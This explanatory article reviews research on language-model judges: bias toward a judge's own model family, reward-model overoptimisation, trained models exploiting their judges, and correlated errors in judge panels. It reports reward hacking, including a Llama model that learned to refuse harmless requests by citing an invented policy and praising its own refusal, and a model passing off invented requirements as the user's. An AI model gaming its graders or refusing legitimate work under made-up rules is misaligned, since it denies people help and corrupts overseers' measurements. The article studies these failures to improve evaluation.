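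Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult problems in 14 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's CAPA scores and true accuracy. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer.

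Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation is due to accuracy, because accurate models tend to resemble capable judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent in the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51 per cent.

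Shared errors are closer to circular evaluation than a preference for familiar prose is. A judge that has the same factual error as a model will mark the resulting wrong answer as right, just as a safety judge could pass a dangerous instruction that both it and the model fail to detect. However, the correlations compare whole models and do not show that the extra marks went to shared mistakes. Similar models may also write alike, so the extra marks could reflect style instead.

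This kind of overlap can also occur between models from different families. Li et al. (2026) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges also favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge.

### Differences between judges

More recent judges do not all favour their own developer. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges reassess 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For each judge, they measured how much more it supported a developer's systems than the voters had, then subtracted the average of the same figure for the other developers:

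| Judge | Developer | Extra support for its own developer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | +19.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | +17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | +12.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | −3.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | −13.6 |

So two judges from the same developer erred in opposite directions, and knowing who made a judge is not enough to correct its scores. GPT-6 Luna's largest departure from the voters was 24.5 points in favour of Anthropic's systems. Poor judgment may explain part of this. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off and barely agreed with the voters. A judge that chose at random would also raise systems that voters ranked low, and the three Anthropic systems were the voters' bottom three of nine. The voters are not an objective standard either, since they may reward presentation over correctness.

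When judges give scores instead of choosing between answers, a judge's overall strictness can hide a preference for its own developer's models. In *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional conversation, GPT-5.1's scores in Chinese were only 0.016 points higher than the other judges' for OpenAI's models, but 0.263 points lower for models unrelated to any of the judges. The difference of 0.279 points measures how much GPT-5.1 favored OpenAI's models over the unrelated ones. Leaving out GPT-5.1's scores for its own conversations reduced this difference only to 0.263.

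Results also vary by task. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical evaluation, all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, found that Google's judge clearly favored Google's models, while the Anthropic and OpenAI judges showed little or no preference for their own developers' models.

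### Models that count their own refusals

In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) asked several models to judge refusals. They tested ten openly available models and a modified version of each that was meant to refuse less. Seven of the ten were versions of SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the others were Qwen3, Llama 3.3 and GLM-4. The 20 systems each answered 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, giving 2,000 answers.

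A judge labelled each answer a refusal or a non-refusal. The written rule counted even a partial attempt to fulfil the request as a non-refusal. The main judge was ChatGPT-5, which is unrelated to the tested models, but the researchers also used some of those models as judges.

SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all of their own families' answers to harmful requests as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 labelled as non-refusals. Qwen3 also reported perfect or near-perfect refusal rates where ChatGPT-5 did not. On the modified systems, however, several judges often counted fewer refusals than ChatGPT-5 did.

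Together, these errors would exaggerate the effect of safety training. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 50 harmful requests with its training intact and 10 of 50 after modification. The true difference is 60 percentage points. If a judge counted 48 refusals in the intact model and 5 in the modified one, the measured difference would be 86 points.

ChatGPT-5's labels have been only partly checked. Two people labelled the 20 systems' answers to five harmful and five harmless requests, 200 answers in all. They agreed on 195 and settled the other five. ChatGPT-5's refusal counts correlated with theirs at about 0.98, compared with 0.79 for GLM-4. But this correlation compares totals for each system, not individual verdicts, so a judge that overcounted refusals by the same number for every system could still score highly. The check also included only five harmful requests, so it didn't cover most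 kinds of harm.

The results do not establish that model family caused the errors. ChatGPT-5 was both the outside judge and by far the strongest, so a weak judge's errors could look like bias towards its own family. SmolLM2 may be too small to detect when an answer opens with a warning but then gives the instructions. A judge that labels almost everything a refusal would also overcount its own family's refusals, even without favouring that family. Agnihotri and colleagues used a crossed design and published refusal counts for each model and judge, but they did not calculate a corrected lift from them.

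### From general preference to safety scores

A general preference for a family's style is limited evidence about safety scores. A judge has more room for taste when choosing the better of two answers than when applying a rule about what counts as a refusal. The 6.7-point lift is also an increase in how often a judge picks an answer, which cannot be converted into points on a refusal rate.

A safety fix usually changes a model without changing its family. A related judge's leniency therefore inflates the measured reduction in harmful answers only if the fix increases that leniency, for instance by teaching the model to open harmful answers with a familiar warning. Ulurmak and Kurban note that refusals may be formatted differently from other answers, so a judge that responds to formatting could introduce this kind of error. Same-family preference is a more immediate problem when a judge ranks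 its own developer's model against a competitor's for safety.

The clearest test on safety data found little effect. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, tested whether AI agents act safely when a task becomes risky, such as shutting down a computer with unsaved work. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each action safe or unsafe, and the majority decided. For each of four models made by the judges' developers, the researchers took 250 cases and replaced the judge from the same developer with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

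| Model tested | Rated safe by the original judges | Rated safe after the replacement | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 76.4% | +0.4 (−1.0 to 1.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.4% | 74.4% | +2.0 (−1.1 to 4.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0% | 79.6% | +0.4 (−0.9 to 1.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4% | 69.6% | +0.8 (−1.3 to 2.9) |

All four differences favour the judge's own developer, but each is only one to five cases out of 250, and every interval includes zero. On these figures, related judges did not seriously distort the scores.

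A single related judge could still be more biased than this, because its vote affects the majority only when the other two judges disagree. If they disagree on 20 per cent of cases and the related judge wrongly passes an extra 10 per cent of its family's actions, the majority result moves by only about 2 points. The judges also received a written explanation of the risk in each case, which would help a judge spot a danger that both it and the model might otherwise have missed. Many safety evaluations provide no such explanation.

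*MHSafeEval* (2026) also reports no family effect, but its test could not have shown one clearly. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each judged whether replies from AI counsellors were harmful. The researchers expected a biased GPT judge to agree with the Gemini judge more often about OpenAI's counsellors. They saw no sign of bias because the judges agreed on 60.3 per cent of replies from GPT-3.5 and 61.9 per cent of those from Gemini 2.5. But if GPT-4o-mini excused harmful replies from its own family and the Gemini judge did not, the two would agree less often about those replies. Agreement rates also don't show which judge was more lenient.

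For five of the eight counsellors, the judges agreed about as often as two coin tosses would. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) also found that judges often disagreed about the same output, and that they were more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on unsafe financial advice. When judges disagree this much for other reasons, a family effect of a few points would be hard to detect without many more cases.

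## Training against one judge and scoring with another

When developers train a model to raise a judge's score, they reward outputs the judge passes by mistake as much as outputs that deserve to pass. Researchers can estimate how many mistaken passes result by rescoring the trained model's outputs with a judge not used in training or against known answers.

Suppose two judges each pass 60 per cent of a model's answers before training. Afterwards the training judge passes 95 per cent and the held-out judge passes 70. The model has gained 35 points on one judge and 10 on the other, a gap of 25 points. If training adds no wrong passes from the held-out judge alone, the two gains break down like this:

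gain on the training judge = real improvement + new wrong passes from that judge alone + new wrong passes from both judges

gain on the held-out judge = real improvement + new wrong passes from both judges

The gap between the training judge's score and the second judge's score reflects only the bad outputs that the training judge alone passes, so it is a minimum estimate of how much that judge overstates the improvement. Outputs that exploit a blind spot both judges share raise both scores and don't widen the gap. Scoring against known answers avoids this problem, but few safety questions have them.

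### Overoptimisation of reward models

Researchers first studied this gap with reward models. A reward model is a language model with an extra output that gives an answer a single score, trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a developer keeps pushing that score up. Paying people to rate answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chat model against a proxy and recorded its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

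They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chat model writes n answers and they keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In both cases they used the KL divergence to measure how far the outputs had moved from the original model's. It is zero when every answer has the same probability under both models. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000 and 10 when n is 60,000.

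If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

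Larger proxies and more labels reduced the damage. Penalising the chat model for moving away from its starting point did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then

expected gold gain = proxy gain × variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

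If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold score keeps rising as long as the proxy score does. But the gold score fell, so the proxies must also have made another kind of error, perhaps because optimisation produced answers unlike any in their training data.

The gold model, the proxies and the chat models all came from the GPT-3 family. That does not affect the result, because the experiment treats the gold score as the truth. It does mean the experiment could not detect answers that the gold model and the proxy both overrated but people would have disliked. A developer whose held-out judge is a large model from the same family as the training judge would miss such answers too.

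*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later research found the same rise and fall from overoptimisation in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

### Reward models from the same pretraining run

Bai et al. (2022) had run a similar test with real preference data. They trained two reward models on separate parts of the data, then used one to train a chat model and the other to score it. As the chat model moved away from its starting point, a gap opened between the two reward models' scores. Both reward models were built from language models with the same pretraining data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) suspected that the shared pretraining made the gap look smaller than it was.

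To find out, they pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of web text they saw. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times, using the same preference data but different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. These scored almost the same on ordinary test data. The largest ones averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy at predicting which summary of a Reddit post people preferred, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

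They came apart under optimisation. Each reward model picked its favourite from a set of outputs, and the other reward models scored the pick. These are the average scores for the largest models:

| Scored by | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of them, with no selection | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| The reward model that picked | 2.88 | 2.29 |
| Reward models from the same pretraining run | 2.63 | 2.10 |
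| Reward models from other pretraining runs | 2.35 | 1.96 |

The measured improvement in summaries was about 17 per cent larger with reward models from the same pretraining run than with those from other runs. For assistant replies, it was about 10 per cent larger. This is a rare direct measurement of how much one kind of grader overlap inflates a score. Most cases of overlap probably inflate scores more, because here even the reward models from other runs shared an architecture, a source of web text and all their preference labels.

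If reward models make different mistakes, averaging several of them should cancel some of the mistakes out. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) built on the gold and proxy experiments and proposed such ensembles as a remedy. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models. On Reddit summaries, outputs that a single reward model picked beat unselected ones 85.3 per cent of the time. Outputs that an ensemble picked won 87.3 per cent of the time when its five models shared one pretraining run, and 90.0 per cent when each came from a different run.

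Those win rates came from a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones. Eisenstein and colleagues worried that its errors might match those of the smaller models, so they also scored outputs with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on that data. PaLM 2's ratings broadly confirmed the advantage of ensembles, but they also showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the outputs worse. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that evaluators trained on the same preference data can overestimate performance.

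PaLM 2 was related to some of the trained models, since the assistant was a small version of PaLM 2. That matters less than it would in a comparison between model families, because PaLM 2 compared the assistant only with an earlier version of the assistant.

Ensembles could not correct mistakes that every member made. After training on an ensemble's scores, about half of the assistant's replies were lists, compared with roughly 8 per cent in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Models trained for factual accuracy left numbers out of news summaries, which avoided the risk of getting them wrong. All the ensemble's members favoured these changes.

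*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the same limit mathematically. If the reward models' errors are unbiased, the gap between the result of training on an ensemble of n models and the best achievable result shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, so an ensemble four times as large roughly halves the gap. Adding models does not reduce errors they all share.

### Judges distilled from the scoring judge

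Two scores can also rise together without real improvement. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold and proxy design with language models as judges, then read the trained models' outputs.

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, as their scoring judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. Some of these smaller judges output a score immediately, while others were trained to reason first by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning (a form of distillation) and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores. Liu and colleagues then used the smaller judges to train three chat models, one Llama and two Qwen, for up to 1,200 steps.

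The judges that did not reason produced results similar to those from 2022. Most of the chat models eventually got the top score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter distilled judges, the scores from both judges rose. The gpt-oss-120b scores climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Anyone looking only at the gap would have concluded that the training had worked.

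The outputs, however, showed that the Llama model had learned to refuse harmless requests, such as a request for a short essay on good habits. Its refusals cited an invented policy forbidding the task and included an assessment praising the refusal. Liu and colleagues found this behaviour consistently in the 100 or so outputs they read. In an example they published, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real and gave the refusal a 9. It was already instructed to mark down answers written to win a high score, and further warnings about this particular trick did not help.

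An ordinary test of the judges would not have predicted any of these results. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 fixed examples, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Did the trained models' high scores carry over to gpt-oss-120b? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, distilled reasoning | 85.94 | Yes |
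| Qwen3-8B, distilled reasoning | 89.34 | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.10 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning without distillation | 85.99 | No |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | No |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with scoring guides from gpt-oss-120b | 89.72 | No |

The judges without distillation still learned from gpt-oss-120b's scores, but not from its reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter version agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well as its distilled counterpart, and the judge with the highest agreement was among those whose models failed. All 738 examples came from models that had not trained against these judges, so they contained few of the outputs that such training would produce.

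Distillation may have mattered so much because the small judges inherited gpt-oss-120b's blind spot along with its reasoning, so a trick that worked on them also worked on gpt-oss-120b. Alternatively, the distilled judges may have been harder to exploit, so cruder tricks failed and training continued until the chat model found one that works on strong judges in general. Liu and colleagues found that distilled judges that reasoned at greater length produced higher-scoring models, which fits either explanation.

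Scores given by GPT-4.1 provide some evidence for the second. It is the judge for Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that compares each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The Llama model scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 with 85.2 and just below OpenAI's o3 with 92.4. A version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers did better, scoring 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on hard technical questions. It did this partly by presenting invented requirements as though the user had asked for them, which GPT-4.1 tended to accept as genuine.

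GPT-4.1 took no part in the training, so it is a held-out judge, and neither it nor gpt-oss-120b belongs to the Llama family. But OpenAI made both judges, so they may share a weakness that judges from other developers lack. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5, which Arena-Hard also supports as a judge, because GPT-4.1's results are easier to reproduce. They did not test whether a judge from another developer would have given the same high scores.

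The behaviour is a particular problem for safety evaluation. A model that refuses almost everything would presumably have a very high refusal rate on harmful requests, and a judge that accepts invented policies would not count the model's refusals of harmless requests as errors. In this experiment, people discovered the problem by reading the answers.

### Arithmetic problems with known answers

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) avoided the need for a trustworthy scoring judge by using GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems with known answers. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges from several families. Each judge received the problem and the model's solution, but not the correct answer, and classified the solution as right or wrong. Wang then measured the models' accuracy on 200 problems not used in training.

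These are the results for the smaller model after 150 steps:

| Training judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
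| None (rewarded for correct answers) | – | 33% → 32% |

With the Qwen2.5-3B judge, acceptance rose by 34 percentage points while accuracy fell by 8. The larger model's accuracy started at 61 per cent and ended between 43 and 61 per cent, depending on the judge, although every judge whose verdicts Wang recorded accepted more of its answers.

Most of the wrong answers were fluent solutions with a small mistake. In one that the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

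The control in the last row of the table rewarded the model for correct answers instead of a judge's approval. On a larger set of 500 problems, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.3 to 9.6. The training method therefore worked for that model, and its lack of improvement under the judges was due to their scores. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, and its interval included zero, so the judges may not have caused its flat accuracy under the better ones. The training method is less likely to explain its steep falls under the weaker judges, since its accuracy barely changed in the control.

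Accuracy measured against known answers can still mislead if a developer measures it on the training problems. With the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the smaller model's accuracy on its training problems rose from 24 per cent to a peak of 39. Wang examined four such cases and found that most of the rise came from the model's random samples becoming more like its single most likely answer. The most likely answers had not detectably improved.

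All the trained models belonged to the Qwen family, so the experiment also gives a rough test of whether a related judge is easier to exploit. It was not. To compare judges, Wang calculated

share of resistance lost = (final false pass rate − initial false pass rate) / (1 − initial false pass rate)

where the false pass rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts. For the smaller model, the Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters went from 16 to 47 per cent, a loss of 0.37. The Llama judge with 8 billion lost 0.67, and the OLMo judge with 7 billion lost 0.85. The Qwen judge had also been the best of the three at telling right answers from wrong ones before training began. A judge's accuracy seems to have mattered more here than its family, though three judges are too few to separate the two.

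Wang also tested whether a judge from another family would have caught the errors, by having Llama-3.2-3B rescore wrong answers that the Qwen judges had come to accept. On the same scale, 0 means that Llama passed these answers no more often than wrong answers from before training. Errors learned from the weakest Qwen judge scored 0.05 for the smaller model and −0.18 for the larger one. Errors learned from the two stronger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, although the 7-billion-parameter judge's set included some correct answers that the automatic marking had misread. So a judge from another family would have caught most of these errors, but fewer of those learned from a stronger judge. Wang cites an earlier experiment by Zhou (2026), in which models trained on their own judgements also produced errors that judges from other families accepted.

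The models were small, and the judges answered yes or no without reasoning, so the results don't show how often a current large judge would accept an incorrect sum. Harmfulness also lacks the clear right answers that arithmetic has.

### Judges related to the writer of the training data

A judge that is unrelated to the trained model can still be related to the model that wrote the training examples. Developers often train a small model on answers from a larger one. A Llama model trained on examples written by GPT-5 picks up some of GPT-5's phrasing and habits, and perhaps some of its mistakes. Another OpenAI model may then rate the Llama model's answers too highly. Li et al. call this preference leakage.

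A reader who checks only whether the judge and the trained model share a family will miss a link between the judge and the source of the training examples. The reader can't identify that source from the trained model's name, and developers do not always publish it. The judge may also never have scored anything during training, so it can meet the definition of a held-out judge.

Researchers can measure preference leakage with a crossed design like the one used for same-family preference. They train two copies of a model, each on examples from a different writer model. Two judges, one related to each writer, then evaluate both copies. The researchers check whether each judge favors the copy trained on the related writer's examples more than the other judge does.

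The training examples in a safety fix are often refusals. If a model related to the one that wrote them later counts refusals, it might wrongly count a harmful answer as a refusal because it opens with a familiar warning. This is a guess about how preference leakage would affect a refusal rate, since the evidence for leakage comes from general preferences.

### A safety study that swaps its judges

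Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used two judges and never scored a model with the same judge that had trained it. The models were agents, meaning language models that use tools to carry out tasks. In ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, an agent might be asked to increase a patient's medication without being told the new dose. A safe agent asks for the dose instead of guessing.

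GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 32B each scored thousands of transcripts for safety on a scale from 0 to 3. Plaut turned the scores into pairs of transcripts for the same task, one much safer than the other, and trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 to prefer the safer one. Qwen 3 32B then graded the models trained on GPT-5 mini's scores, and GPT-5 mini graded those trained on Qwen 3 32B's scores, both on new tasks. The aim was to check that the models had not just learned one judge's quirks.

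Models trained on one judge's scores also improved on the other's. In the setting that let the models change most, safety training on GPT-5 mini's scores raised the average safety score given by Qwen 3 32B from 1.57 to 2.53. Training on Qwen 3 32B's scores raised the average given by GPT-5 mini from 1.13 to 2.25. The paper's main finding, that about 84 per cent of the safety gain survived further training for helpfulness, is also based on scores from the judge that had not supplied the training pairs.

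But the paper does not report the gap, because it gives no scores for the trained models from their own training judges. Readers can't tell whether the gain would have been 1.0 points or 1.4 under those judges. Scoring the existing transcripts with them would have supplied the missing figure.

The swap also leaves one family connection in place, because Qwen 2.5 7B was among the trained models and Qwen 3 32B among the judges. The paper's data allow a check on this. Both judges scored the same transcripts from 28 versions of models that Plaut had not yet trained, and averaging the published scores by family gives:

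| Models that wrote the transcripts | Safety score from Qwen 3 32B | Safety score from GPT-5 mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Qwen versions | 1.66 | 1.25 | 0.41 |
| 9 OpenAI models | 2.12 | 1.82 | 0.30 |
| 7 others | 1.48 | 1.05 | 0.43 |

Qwen 3 32B gave more lenient scores than GPT-5 mini to every group of models, but it was no more lenient towards Qwen models than towards unrelated ones. The gap between the two judges was smallest for OpenAI's models. GPT-5 mini may have favoured those models by about 0.1 points, or the judges' scores may have differed less on transcripts that were safer to begin with.

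Preference leakage is a more serious concern in this study. The open models produced few safe transcripts, so Plaut added nine OpenAI models, including GPT-5 mini, to provide more. These models probably often produced the safer transcript in a training pair. GPT-5 mini did not choose the pairs for the models trained on Qwen 3 32B's scores, but it later graded those models, which had been trained partly on transcripts from it and other OpenAI models.

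The gain was larger under GPT-5 mini, about 1.1 points compared with 1.0, as preference leakage would predict. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5 mini's scores also started lower and had more room to rise. Plaut did not use Mistral NeMo to write transcripts, in order to check whether the other three models were benefiting from having their own transcripts in the training data. Mistral NeMo's results were similar to theirs. That check does not address the judges' connection to the models that wrote the transcripts.

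Both judges received the same scoring rules and, for each task, the same list of possible risks, which the agent did not see. The list was not exhaustive, so both judges might overlook a danger it left out.

### Rewards from simple rules, scored by a larger relative

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported results from both the training reward and a separate judge. They trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones, using rewards based on simple rules instead of a judge. The crudest rule scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. The score from a better rule was also based on keywords from a reference answer.

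The scoring judge was Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model from the same family as the trained models. It compared each trained model's answers with those from before reinforcement learning, on a scale from 0 to 10, and labelled answers that exploited the reward without doing the task.

| Reward rule | Trained model's size (billions of parameters) | Answers labelled as exploiting the reward | Average change in quality |
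|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 2 | 42.6% | −0.98 |
| Form only | 32 | 18.3% | −0.64 |
| Form and keywords | 2 | 25.5% | +0.21 |
| Form and keywords | 32 | 11.9% | +0.22 |

With the crudest rule, the smallest model's reward rose throughout training while the judge's ratings of its answers fell. Even the largest model gave worse answers than before in 54.9 per cent of comparisons. Yao and colleagues' "reward-oracle gap" is the average change in quality alone, so seeing the gap in the sense used here requires comparing that change with the change in reward.

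They also checked whether training had created the problem or merely failed to fix it, by measuring the share of exploiting answers among those whose reward had gone up. In several settings this share was higher than the share among all answers, which suggests that the reward was selecting for exploiting answers.

Here too, the judge compared each model only with its earlier version, so the family connection gives little reason to doubt the declines. The small improvements under the keyword rule are less certain, because Qwen3-VL-235B may misread the same pictures and miss the same risks as the smaller models in its family.

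For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues also used their judge, a large model, during training to check whether an answer's description matched the picture. They found less exploitation than with a keyword check. If the same model also labelled the final answers, the lower figure could partly reflect what the trained model had learned about its judge. The chart questions have known answers, so accuracy on them would show whether the improvement was real.

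## Whether a panel of judges is an independent check

A research group that distrusts a single judge can ask several and take the majority verdict. Judges from different makers should make different mistakes, so if one passes a harmful answer, the others should outvote it.

### The effective number of judges

The argument for majority voting goes back to a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent, adding voters brings the majority's chance of being right closer to 100 per cent. When such judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time on a panel of three and 98 per cent on a panel of nine.

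These gains depend on the judges' errors being independent. Suppose two judges each miss 20 per cent of harmful answers. If their misses are independent, 4 per cent of harmful answers get past both judges. If the correlation between their misses is r, that share is 0.04 + 0.16 × r, which is 10.4 per cent when r is 0.4.

A formula from survey sampling converts the correlation into an effective number of judges:

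n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges on the panel and r is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. The result, n, is the number of fully independent judges whose average verdict would vary as much as the panel's. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391,

n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

At that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise n above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

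The formula measures how redundant the judges are, not how accurate they are. If nine judges each decided by tossing a coin, their verdicts would be independent and n would be 9, but the verdicts would contain no information about whether an answer is harmful.

### Nine judges from seven families

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They were tested on language inference, not safety, using three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether the first of two sentences implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct.

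Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would have been if the judges had made their usual kinds of mistake independently, allowing for some items being harder than others. In RewardBench, shown in the last row, judges choose the better of two chat answers.

| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
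| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Some of these items were ambiguous, since 36 of the 51 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because the effective number of judges was only 2.67 even on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed.

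The judges agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 per cent.

Choosing judges from different families made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for the rest. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

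More complex ways of combining the votes did not help much either. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the MNLI result from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent. A method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes did best on AlphaNLI, where it added 0.8 points and closed about 11 per cent of the gap to the independent prediction. Weights based on the correlations closed 21 per cent of the gap on RewardBench but made the AlphaNLI result worse.

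A team without labelled examples can still use a panel to avoid relying on a bad judge. The nine judges averaged 67.5 per cent on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel. Picking the best judge instead would require labels, and the best judge on MNLI, Qwen3-32B, was not the best on SNLI. Verga et al. (2024), who popularised panels of smaller models in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, may have reached a more favourable conclusion because, according to Kohli, they compared the panel with the average individual judge.

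### Correlated errors across hundreds of models

Models other than Kohli's nine judges also tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. For every pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if models picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random.

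Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But a panel still fails if every member chooses the same tempting wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues then looked for what predicted this agreement. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, and two with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On Helm, the company effect was only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average shared about 5.5 points more of its wrong answers with others. Goel and colleagues found the same tendency with their CAPA measure. A panel made up of the best model from each company may therefore be less diverse than it appears.

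Models from different companies can also be connected in ways that aren't public. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence because vendors train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. It also cites two experiments. In one, majority voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, combining models improved reliability less than half as much as independence would predict.

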